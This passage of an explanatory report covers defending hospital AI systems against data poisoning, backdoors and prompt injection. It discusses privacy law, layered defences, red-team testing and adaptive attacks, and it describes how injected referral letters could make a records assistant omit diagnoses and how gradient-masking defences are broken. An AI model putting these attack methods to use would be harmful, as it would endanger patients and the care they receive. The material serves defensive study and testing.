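| Critical | Makes clinical decisions directly, or uses health data on a large scale | Full assessment and committee approval | Annual |
| High | Influences clinical work or uses significant health data | Comprehensive assessment and committee review | "Biannual" |
| Moderate | Automates administration with limited health data | Department review | Annual |
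| Low | General office tool with no health data | Entry in the inventory | None specified |

The triage model and probably the records assistant would be critical. The reassessment schedule is inconsistent whichever way "biannual" is read. If it means twice a year, high-risk systems are reviewed more often than critical ones. If it means every two years, they are reviewed less often than moderate ones. A hospital should set its own schedule and also review a system after each retraining that could change its decisions.

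The guide often uses the word "must", which it defines as a baseline requirement, but its disclaimer states that the guide is voluntary and that following it does not guarantee legal compliance. At one point, the guide also describes section 524B as if it were part of HIPAA. Compliance staff should therefore check the guide's legal references before copying them into hospital policy.

### Does privacy law protect poisoners?

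Abtahi argues that the laws protecting patients also create blind spots for attackers to use. The clearest example is the fake-patient attack, in which several hundred recruits describe scripted symptoms to doctors. The argument has three premises:

1. Investigators can find the pattern only by comparing many patients' records.
2. Privacy law restricts such comparisons without consent or another clear legal basis.
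3. Legal action against the attackers depends on evidence that only the comparison could supply.

The first premise is reasonable for fake patients, since each visit looks normal on its own, but much weaker for the radiology insider. Signed manifests, access logs and contribution limits track which accounts changed the data, and investigators can use them without comparing patients' medical histories. These records are personal data about staff, so employment law may limit this monitoring. Screening tools do compare patients' images, but training does too, so a hospital with a lawful basis for training on a million X-rays should find it easier to justify checking the same X-rays for tampering.

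Whether the second premise holds depends on the country. In the US, the HIPAA Privacy Rule lets a hospital use records without asking patients for "health care operations", which include auditing and detecting fraud and abuse. Abtahi mentions ethics board approval, removing patients' identities and data-use agreements as conditions, but these mainly concern research and sharing. A hospital that checks its own records for poisoning would usually need none of them, although it should use no more information than the check requires.

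European hospitals need a legal basis under Article 6 of the GDPR and, for health data, an exception under Article 9. The legal basis is fairly easy to find. A private hospital can rely on its legitimate interest in security, which the GDPR's introductory text recognises. Public hospitals can't use that basis for their official tasks, but they can rely on a legal obligation or on the public task itself.

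Article 9 is harder to satisfy, and is the strongest part of the privacy argument, because it has no general exception for security. Abtahi points to the public health exception, which covers the quality and safety of health care and medical devices. Another exception covers the management of health services. Both usually depend on a further EU or national law, so a search that is lawful in one country may be legally doubtful in another.

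Abtahi also reads Articles 6, 9 and 22 together as requiring explicit consent for automated pattern analysis with legal or similarly significant effects. But Article 22 covers decisions made solely by software, not analysis as such, and consent is only one of its exceptions. Refusing a patient's next appointment is a decision about their care, but leaving a visit out of the training data is not. A hospital could therefore treat everyone who comes and use the search only to choose training data. This would also avoid most of the conflict with laws against discrimination and laws guaranteeing emergency care. Bias would remain a risk, since leaving out many genuine records from one group could make the model worse for that group.

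A hospital needs evidence to sue someone, but it can start routine security checks without evidence of an attack, because Article 32 of the GDPR and the HIPAA Security Rule both require protection based on risk. The need for evidence is more of a problem when the hospital wants records from another organisation. That organisation may refuse to share them without proof that something is wrong, even if the hospital needs the records to find that proof.

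Abtahi concedes that these are "substantive operational hurdles rather than insurmountable legal barriers". A hospital would have to write a monitoring protocol, document why it needs the search and show that the search does not discriminate. Because those tasks take time and legal advice, privacy law can delay detection even where it permits the search, and a cautious hospital may decide not to search at all.

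### Searching without exposing everyone

A hospital can make a search less intrusive by replacing names with codes and running it inside its own network. To find the fake patients, software could look for groups of visits with the same unusual complaint, similar timing and repeated phrases. Many genuine patients also use one of the phrases in Abtahi's scenario, "started after changing my diet", so no single phrase is enough to identify a recruit. A small team would restore the names only for groups that passed a set threshold.

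The false alarm rate then measures both accuracy and intrusion on privacy. Suppose 300 of a million patients are fake, and the search finds 80% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the others. The team would open the records of 240 fake patients and about 1,000 genuine ones. At a 1% false alarm rate, it would open the records of about 10,000 genuine patients, which would be much harder to justify legally.

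If the recruits spread their visits over ten health systems, each would see only about 30 of them. HIPAA makes it difficult to combine the records, because it generally allows one US provider to share a patient's data for another's fraud checks only if both have had a relationship with that patient. The health systems could instead exchange the suspicious phrases and dates, without patient details, and each could search its own records. In shared training, secure aggregation can similarly protect privacy by hiding the source of an update, so the participants may need to agree in advance how to trace one.

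### Does the new bias rule help?

The European Union added Article 4a to the AI Act in July 2026. It allows organisations to process special categories of data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The earlier rule covered only providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a also covers organisations that use those systems, as well as providers and users of other AI. Article 4a is already in force, well before the deadlines for Article 15.

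An attack aimed at one group produces a bias, and although Article 4a does not mention poisoning, its wording does not require the bias to be accidental. The article therefore seems to support both the monthly counts by group that could reveal such an attack and the work to repair the model. If the triage model misses pneumonia mainly in one ethnic group, for example, the hospital needs to know patients' ethnicity to find and correct the pattern. An employer could similarly use ethnicity data to check whether its hiring model had started to reject one group more often.

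The article gives much less support for investigating the attacker. It would not cover a search for a backdoor that affects all patients equally, because that is not bias in the sense the article uses. Its conditions also get in the way:

- The organisation must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not be enough.
- No other party may receive or access the sensitive data, which would rule out a comparison between hospitals and probably an outside forensic firm.
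- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

The last condition could require a hospital to delete evidence as soon as it has repaired the model. To keep the evidence, it would need a separate legal basis, such as preparing a legal claim.

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't fill the gap either. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the amended Act, shows that the Act leaves the GDPR unchanged apart from Article 4a and a rule for supervised test programmes. A provider may therefore have a duty to detect poisoning but still need an exception under Article 9 of the GDPR to examine the health data. Lawmakers could solve this with a security provision modelled on Article 4a. A separate plan to amend the GDPR was still under discussion on 22 June 2026, the date of the Council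 of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

Some hospitals also have too few patients to count errors by group safely. If only three patients from a small group had pneumonia in a month, a table of errors by group could reveal who they were. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends measuring performance by race, gender, age and income, but acknowledges that this may put privacy at risk in small facilities. A small hospital could count errors over a year instead of a month, but it would take longer to notice an attack.

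### Deletion requests and evidence

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, people can ask an organisation to erase their data. The organisation can refuse if a law requires it to keep the data or if it needs the data for a legal claim. HIPAA lets patients request corrections but gives them no general right to deletion. The Health Sector Coordinating Council still lists HIPAA among the laws that might lead to deletion requests.

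Suppose a patient asks the hospital to remove an X-ray from its training data, and nobody suspects an attack. The hospital probably can't keep the image just because it might one day be evidence. But it can delete the image and keep its hash in the signed manifest, so investigators can still see when the image arrived and who added it. The hash may count as personal data if someone could link it to the patient, so the hospital should restrict access to it.

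Attackers could abuse the right to erasure. Recruits posing as patients could wait until the model had learned from their visits, then ask the hospital to erase its training copies of their records. Medical records laws would often require the hospital to keep the original notes, which investigators could still examine. If the hospital already suspected an attack, it would have a stronger reason to keep a sealed copy of the training data as well.

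The rule on data minimisation is easier to reconcile with security, because it lets a hospital keep the data its stated purpose needs, but no more. A hospital that names security as a purpose from the start can justify a limited log, but it would struggle to justify keeping every conversation with the records assistant indefinitely.

Retention periods may still be too short. The AI Act will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, unless privacy law or another law provides otherwise. Abtahi estimates that it would take six to twelve months to discover the pneumonia attack and three to five years to discover one on organ allocation. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends keeping every deployed version of a model. For clinical models, it also recommends keeping the training data for as long as patients can sue for malpractice,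 or longer if the FDA requires it. If patients had two years to sue, the data would be kept long enough to discover the pneumonia attack but not the one on organ allocation.

### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space, which the EU created by regulation in 2025, will make it easier for approved researchers and companies to use health data from all 27 member states. National bodies will decide who gets access. Abtahi expects these bodies to support federated learning across borders and warns that three to five compromised member states (11% to 19% of participants) could together poison a shared model. Privacy protections could delay discovery of the poisoning by an estimated 12 to 24 months.

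The scenario is possible but assumes a lot. The regulation doesn't require federated learning, and an attacker would find it much easier to place an insider in one hospital than to control the updates from several countries. With 27 participants, Krum could in principle withstand up to 12 attackers, more than twice as many as Abtahi imagines. Krum might also discard legitimate updates from countries whose patients differ from the rest.

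The data space could also make some attacks easier to find. Abtahi suggests that if models trained in different countries disagree about one group of patients, this could reveal that one of the models was trained on poisoned data. The regulation allows approved users to test algorithms and study the safety of health care, which may give investigators a clearer legal route to data from several countries. Most of these rules will apply only from March 2029. The Commission must adopt the detailed measures by March 2027, and Abtahi wants them to include robust aggregation, adversarial testing and security certification for vendors.

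## Testing the layers separately and together

Article 32 of the GDPR requires organisations to test their security measures regularly, but it doesn't specify how to test them together. Layers that each perform well in separate tests still protect little better than one layer if they all miss the same attacks.

### The arithmetic of shared weaknesses

Suppose an attack has to pass three layers, and each layer misses 10% of attacks. If the layers fail independently, 0.1% of attacks get through (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001).

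Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness common to all three layers, and that each layer still misses 10% overall. Of every 100 attacks, each layer misses those five and another five of the remaining 95, or about 5.3% of them. The share that gets through is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 5%,

which is fifty times more. Testing one layer at a time would not reveal the difference, because every layer stops 90% of attacks in both cases.

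Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, a design for AI guardrails unrelated to the poison detector of the same name, gives a general formula. If all the layers fail together with probability γ, and otherwise fail independently at rates ε₁, ε₂ and so on, the chance that an attack passes every layer is at most

γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × …

Adding layers shrinks only the second term, so ten layers would still let about 5% of attacks through. If an organisation doesn't know how its layers' failures overlap, it can assume only that the stack misses no more attacks than its best layer does.

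*Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on the Large Hadron Collider, warns that the number of barriers does not show how well they work together. Different kinds of barriers help, but they can still fail for the same reason. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a similar result in software. Knight and Leveson found that programs written independently from one specification failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, because people with similar training make similar mistakes.

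Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often different controls on AI agents miss the same harmful actions. The test covered 560 actions that should be blocked, such as deleting a database. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% were missed by both, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. A set of written rules missed 13.4%. The rules and one of the judges both missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected under independence.

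Yang converts such results into a number of equivalent independent layers:

n = ln(share that all layers miss) ÷ ln(typical miss rate of one layer).

The typical rate is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates. The two judges were equivalent to about 1.3 layers, and the three hypothetical layers with the shared weakness are also equivalent to only 1.3. Using judges from different companies helped little. The rules with one judge were equivalent to about two layers, but rules do not always complement a judge well. They missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in a set about cloud systems, which they were not written to cover.

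Some layers can't detect certain attacks at all. Using assumed detection rates, Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026) calculate in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* that a filter on users' questions lowers the success rate of injections hidden in documents only from 80% to 76%, because the filter doesn't check the documents. They also warn that two filters can both miss an attack if neither can process the language it is written in. A layer that stops no attacks can still add false alarms. If three layers each flag a different 2% of harmless letters, staff have to review 6% of them.

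### Why averages mislead

The 5% in the example is a share of test attacks. An attacker who finds the shared weakness will use it every time, and the stack will then stop none of that attacker's attempts. Equipment failure is different because a valve fault isn't deliberately timed to coincide with a broken alarm.

*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested eight injection attacks on medical systems made up of several AI agents. Against one undefended system, the attacks succeeded 28.7% of the time on average, but the rate ranged from 4.1% for the weakest attack to 79.5% for the strongest. The average also depends on which attacks testers choose. Counting the two weakest attacks twice would lower it to 24.0% without making the system any safer. A hospital should therefore report the result for each attack separately and judge the combined layers mainly by the worst result.

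### A test protocol

A hospital can test a stack in six steps:

1. **Define the attacker.** State what the attacker can access, what they know and what they want. An insider with one login and an outside clinic need separate tests.
2. **Define success.** Decide before the test what counts as a successful attack and what result would be acceptable.
3. **Compare setups.** Run the same attacks and harmless inputs with no added layers, with each layer alone, with the full stack, and with the full stack minus one layer at a time.
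4. **Record the costs.** Measure attack success, clean accuracy, false alarms, delay and staff time, and break the results down by patient group.
5. **Adapt the attacks.** Give testers the details of the full stack and time to design attacks against it.
6. **Repeat.** Run the test again after each retraining and each vendor update.

For three or more layers, step 3 needs 2n + 2 setups, where n is the number of layers. Three layers need eight setups and six need 14, while testing every possible combination of six layers would need 64.

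Yang's study shows why step 2 matters. Some of its judges could refer an action to a person instead of blocking it. One judge missed 1.4% of harmful actions if referrals counted as catches, but 9.8% if they didn't. Changing how referrals were counted reversed five of the study's conclusions. A hospital should count a flagged letter as stopped only if someone will review it before the assistant uses it.

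The full stack needs its own test because layers affect each other. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, combined seven safeguards for language models. In every comparison precise enough to judge, estimates based on the separate safeguards understated how often attacks got through the full stack. The estimates also put the refusal rate for harmless test requests at 60%, but the actual rate was 83%.

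Everything except the layers has to stay the same between setups. *The Price of Safety* (2026), which measured the drawbacks of four defences for AI agents' stored memories, used the same model, questions and search settings throughout. It also gave each run separate storage so that runs could not affect each other. Even so, combining the defences initially cut one of them off from the memory store, and it failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the software crashed. They warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result, so testers should confirm that each layer is running.

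Testers should also log the version of every model. One of Yang's judges ran on a different version from the one requested in 50 of 112 batches, and most of those batches showed no other sign of the change.

Small tests can't support strong claims. If none of 100 attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attacks without a success, and even that result applies only to attacks like those in the test.

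### Applying the protocol to the records assistant

In this example, a dishonest clinic can send referral letters but never sees the assistant's answers. It wants the assistant to omit a diagnosis that appears in the hospital's own notes. The hospital has three layers:

- The hidden-text check is ordinary software that looks for text a reader can't see.
- The classifier is a language model that flags injected instructions.
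- The checker is another language model, which compares the finished summary with the patient's notes and corrects omissions.

The values below are illustrative, not measured. They assume 1,000 malicious test letters, 2,000 harmless letters a day and two minutes of staff time per flagged letter.

| Setup | Attack success | Accurate summaries of harmless letters | Harmless letters flagged | Flagged among letters not in English | Added delay | Staff time per day |
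|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added layers | 30% | 96% | 0% | 0% | 0 s | 0 min |
| Hidden-text check only | 18% | 96% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1 s | 8 min |
| Classifier only | 6% | 96% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 1 s | 40 min |
| Checker only | 7% | 98% | 1.5% | 4.0% | 4 s | 60 min |
| All three | 2.4% | 98% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 6 s | 107 min |
| All but the hidden-text check | 4.0% | 98% | 2.5% | 9.8% | 5 s | 99 min |
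| All but the classifier | 4.2% | 98% | 1.7% | 4.2% | 5 s | 68 min |
| All but the checker | 3.6% | 96% | 1.2% | 6.2% | 2 s | 48 min |
| All three, against attacks designed for them | 25% | 98% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 6 s | 107 min |

With all the layers working together, 2.4% of attacks succeed, compared with 6% for the best single layer. If the layers failed independently, about 0.8% would succeed. The actual rate is higher because the classifier and the checker are both language models and miss many of the same letters.

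A layer's score on its own is a poor guide to whether it is worth adding. The hidden-text check looks weak alone, but removing it raises attack success from 2.4% to 4.0%, nearly as much as removing the classifier does. Yang found the reverse in real data, where extra rules cut the rule set's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but caught nothing that stacks of three judges had missed.

The checker stops the fewest additional attacks and takes the most time, but the hospital might keep it anyway because it also catches ordinary omissions. The full stack has a more serious problem: it holds up nearly one in ten non-English letters, which could delay care for those patients. This isn't visible in the overall figure of 2.7%. The last row shows why the hospital shouldn't treat 2.4% as its real risk.

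Testing the chest X-ray model takes more work because every setup that changes the training data or method needs a newly trained model. Eight setups with five training runs each would require 40 models. The hospital could first test the model with no added layers, with the best single layer and with the full stack, then remove layers one at a time only if the full stack does best. It also needs to run the attack test on a clean model. If that model ranks 5% of urgent X-rays as routine, a 7% rate after poisoning means the attack added about two percentage points.

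### Adaptive evaluation

Image researchers learned the value of adaptive attacks from defences that failed. An early example was defensive distillation, which trains a second model on the first model's probabilities instead of plain labels. It seemed to stop nearly all attacks until 2017, when Carlini and Wagner published one that succeeded every time in their tests.

Abtahi cites the best-known study of the problem, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner. They examined nine recent defences and found that seven worked mainly by disrupting the attacker's calculations. Their attacks broke six of the seven completely and the seventh partly.

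For example, if the defence first rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels, a slight change usually has no effect, so the attacker's gradient is zero and the attack stalls. But images that fool the model still exist, and an attacker can find them by leaving the rounding out of the gradient calculation and then testing the results on the complete system.

In 2020 Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues broke 13 more defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively, so a test described as adaptive may still be too weak. A useful check is to let the attacker change every pixel without limit. Such an attacker can replace the whole image and should always succeed, so a lower success rate means the test is faulty. Adaptive attacks have also broken recent defences for language models, according to both Yang and Alotaibi and Ahmed.

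The hospital's testers should know each layer's method and thresholds and look for inputs that pass all the layers at once. They should report how long they spent, because failing to break the defences in a month is much stronger evidence that they work than failing in an afternoon. Poisoning tests are slower, since the testers must retrain a model to see whether each attempt worked. A real insider can't retrain the hospital's model, but could practise on a similar one trained on public X-rays.

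### Red teams, benchmarks and certificates

A red team is a group that attacks a system with its owner's permission. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists and shows staff how it works. If the attacks fail, the hospital learns only that this team could not break the system with the time and access it had. Red teams can also test whether people respond to an alarm. Abtahi recommends exercises in which security staff simulate poisoning, which could reveal, for example, that nobody reads the monthly disagreement counts.

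A benchmark runs a fixed set of attacks, so it is good for comparing two versions of a model or spotting a layer that stopped working after an update. It can't show how the system handles attacks outside the set. Developers may also tune a defence to a public benchmark until it passes without becoming much safer. A hospital can add each attack its red team finds to a private benchmark and run it after every retraining.

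Of these methods, only certificates can rule out attacks nobody has thought of, and they do so only for attacks up to a stated size and under stated conditions. Each certificate covers one model's prediction, not the whole route from scanner to radiologist. The hospital can use certificates to focus its red team on attacks that the proofs don't exclude.

### When one defence weakens another

Some defences interfere with each other. Secure aggregation, for example, hides the individual updates that a coordinator needs to calculate a median. Duddu, Zhang and Asokan (2024), in *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts*, identify two reasons why a later defence can undo an earlier one:

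- The earlier defence relies on something that the later one removes. A hospital might train its X-ray model to respond to secretly marked images so that it can recognise a stolen copy. This watermark is technically a backdoor, and adversarial training can suppress it.
- The later defence overwrites changes that the earlier one made to the model.

A common rule of thumb is to combine defences that act at different stages, such as before and during training. When Duddu and colleagues tested 30 new combinations, this rule predicted whether the defences would work together with a balanced accuracy of only 36%, worse than guessing. Checking for the two kinds of conflict raised balanced accuracy to 86%. The check can therefore rule out bad combinations with little effort before testing, but it is sometimes wrong.

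*Landseer* (2026) confirmed earlier findings that adversarial training and backdoor removal interfere with each other. If a hospital has trained its model to resist altered or blurred X-rays and later removes a backdoor, staff should repeat the tests on those X-rays, because the removal may have undone the earlier training.

Combining defences for language models has produced modest gains. *DefenseComposer* (2026) tested pairs of defences against indirect prompt injection. Attacks succeeded 1.7% of the time on average against pairs that combined text filtering with tool restrictions or action checks, about 0.5 percentage points less than against the stronger defence alone. Against pairs that only changed or filtered text, the rate was 7.1%, or 0.3 points less than against the stronger defence. Part of the gap between the two groups comes from the particular defences in each, but the mixed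 pairs still cut successful attacks by about a quarter relative to the stronger defence, compared with 4% for the text-only pairs. Both kinds of pair made the system less useful on harmless tasks.

The closest medical evidence is *MPIB* (Lee, Jang and Choi, 2026), which tested 13 models on medical questions. Some tests hid malicious instructions in documents supplied with the question. One defence cleaned the user's question, another cleaned the documents, and a third did both. The table shows how often five of the models gave answers that could cause serious harm when the attack was in a document.

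| Model | No defence | Question cleaner | Document cleaner | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma 27B | 26.6% | 26.6% | 15.6% | 9.4% |
| Meditron 70B | 53.1% | 45.3% | 42.2% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 37.5% | 35.9% | 32.8% | 34.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.3% | 20.3% | 17.2% | 23.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The combination did best on the first two models but worse than the document cleaner alone on the other three. On the last two, it did worse than no defence. The percentages imply 64 test cases per setup, so these differences are small. Llama 3.1 8B's rise from 20.3% to 23.4%, for example, is only two more harmful answers. The evidence is stronger when moderate harm also counts, because that model's rate then rose from 57.8% to 75.0%, or 11 more cases. Both cleaners ran on the same small language model, so they may have shared weaknesses.

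With the combined defence, Meditron 70B also wrongly refused more harmless medical questions, 33.6%, up from 16.0%. The absolute harm rates are uncertain because another language model graded the answers, and Lee and colleagues counted its unreadable grades, about 27% of those on the attack tests, as unsafe. They describe the defences as diagnostic tools, not products ready for a hospital, so the results are stronger evidence of the need to test combinations than of which combination is best to buy.

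### Published frameworks for health AI

Abtahi's 2026 framework has four layers: detection and monitoring, active defence, policy and governance, and system design. Abtahi selected the measures by reviewing earlier research, used no patient data, and did not test the layers separately or together. Other researchers have tested some of the components, such as adversarial training and robust aggregation, but usually one at a time. The claim that security emerges from the layers' "synergistic interaction" is therefore a hypothesis.

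The framework's detection and active defence layers also overlap, because both use MEDLEY, the proposed system for monitoring disagreement between models. If poison affects all the compared models in the same way, both layers lose that protection. Abtahi expects models with different designs and data to have different weaknesses. That is reasonable when the data differ, but successive versions of the hospital's X-ray model learn from largely the same archive.

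The evidence for the design layer doesn't concern attacks either. Abtahi cites a diabetes model with built-in medical rules that reached an accuracy of up to 80.52%, about the same as models without such rules. This suggests that the rules need not make a model less accurate, but it doesn't show that they stop poisoning. Abtahi's framework is most useful as a checklist, because it matches each of eight attack scenarios to a main defence and backups that a hospital could then test.

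In *Adversarially-Aware Architecture Design for Robust Medical AI Systems*, Gerhart and Iyangar (2025) compared two single defences with a hybrid, using the ISIC 2020 collection of more than 33,000 skin images. The hybrid combined adversarial training with steps that clean the image, including JPEG compression and filters that remove noise.

| Defence | Effect on attacks | Effect on clean accuracy | Other cost |
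|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Success rate fell by 58% | Fell by 12% | Training took 1.8 times as long |
| Defensive distillation | Success rate fell by 38% | Not given | Each prediction took 15% longer |
| Hybrid | Blocked 72% of altered images | Kept 89%, described as a 3% drop | Not given |

The hybrid's accuracy figures are hard to reconcile, because a model that keeps 89% of its original accuracy has lost 11%, not 3%. If 11% is right, the hybrid lost about as much accuracy as the model with adversarial training alone. The paper does not test the image-cleaning steps alone, so it can't show how much each part contributed.

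Gerhart and Iyangar also do not report testing the hybrid against an adaptive attack. JPEG compression involves rounding, which can make a standard gradient attack fail without making the model much safer. The 72% could therefore fall sharply against an attacker who accounts for the compression. The paper also covers poisoning, but its defence results are for altered inputs, so they don't show whether the hybrid would stop an insider from corrupting the training set. A hospital could test the hybrid itself, and should break down the results by skin tone, which the paper does not do for its defences.

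The architecture for health care agents that Maiti describes also lacks a test of the full stack.

### Testing without endangering patients

Testers should never add poison to the live archive or send malicious letters through the real records system. For the X-ray model, they can copy a signed snapshot to an isolated network and poison only the copy. The test system shouldn't be able to write to the archive or the model registry. Testers should sign its models with a separate key that the live triage software rejects, so that nobody can deploy a backdoored model by mistake. Afterwards, staff should delete the test models and check that the archive's hashes have not changed.

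To test the records assistant, the hospital can invent patient files and put a unique string in each. If that string appears in a web request or another patient's summary, the testers know that data has leaked and which file it came from. Using invented files also lets an outside red team test the complete software without seeing a real record. Any outside address in a test attack should belong to the hospital.

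Public data can supply some of the medical content for these tests. Lee and colleagues built their benchmark from published exam and research questions and collected no new patient data. They also left the malicious text for document attacks out of the released test files, which makes the files less useful to attackers. A hospital could do the same when sharing its own tests.

However, synthetic records may be too tidy. Real letters contain scanning errors, contradictory notes and unusual instructions that can confuse a filter, and invented patients may not have the rare diseases that make a screening tool likely to remove a record. A model that generates records from real files can also reproduce parts of those files, so staff should check for close matches before sharing the synthetic records.

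The hospital can avoid most of these problems by dividing the work. Testers can measure attack success on invented or public records. Authorised staff can then measure clean accuracy, false alarms and staff time on real records inside the hospital, since none of these requires an attack. They can also run a new input filter silently alongside the existing system for a few weeks and count what it would have blocked, without delaying any patient's care.
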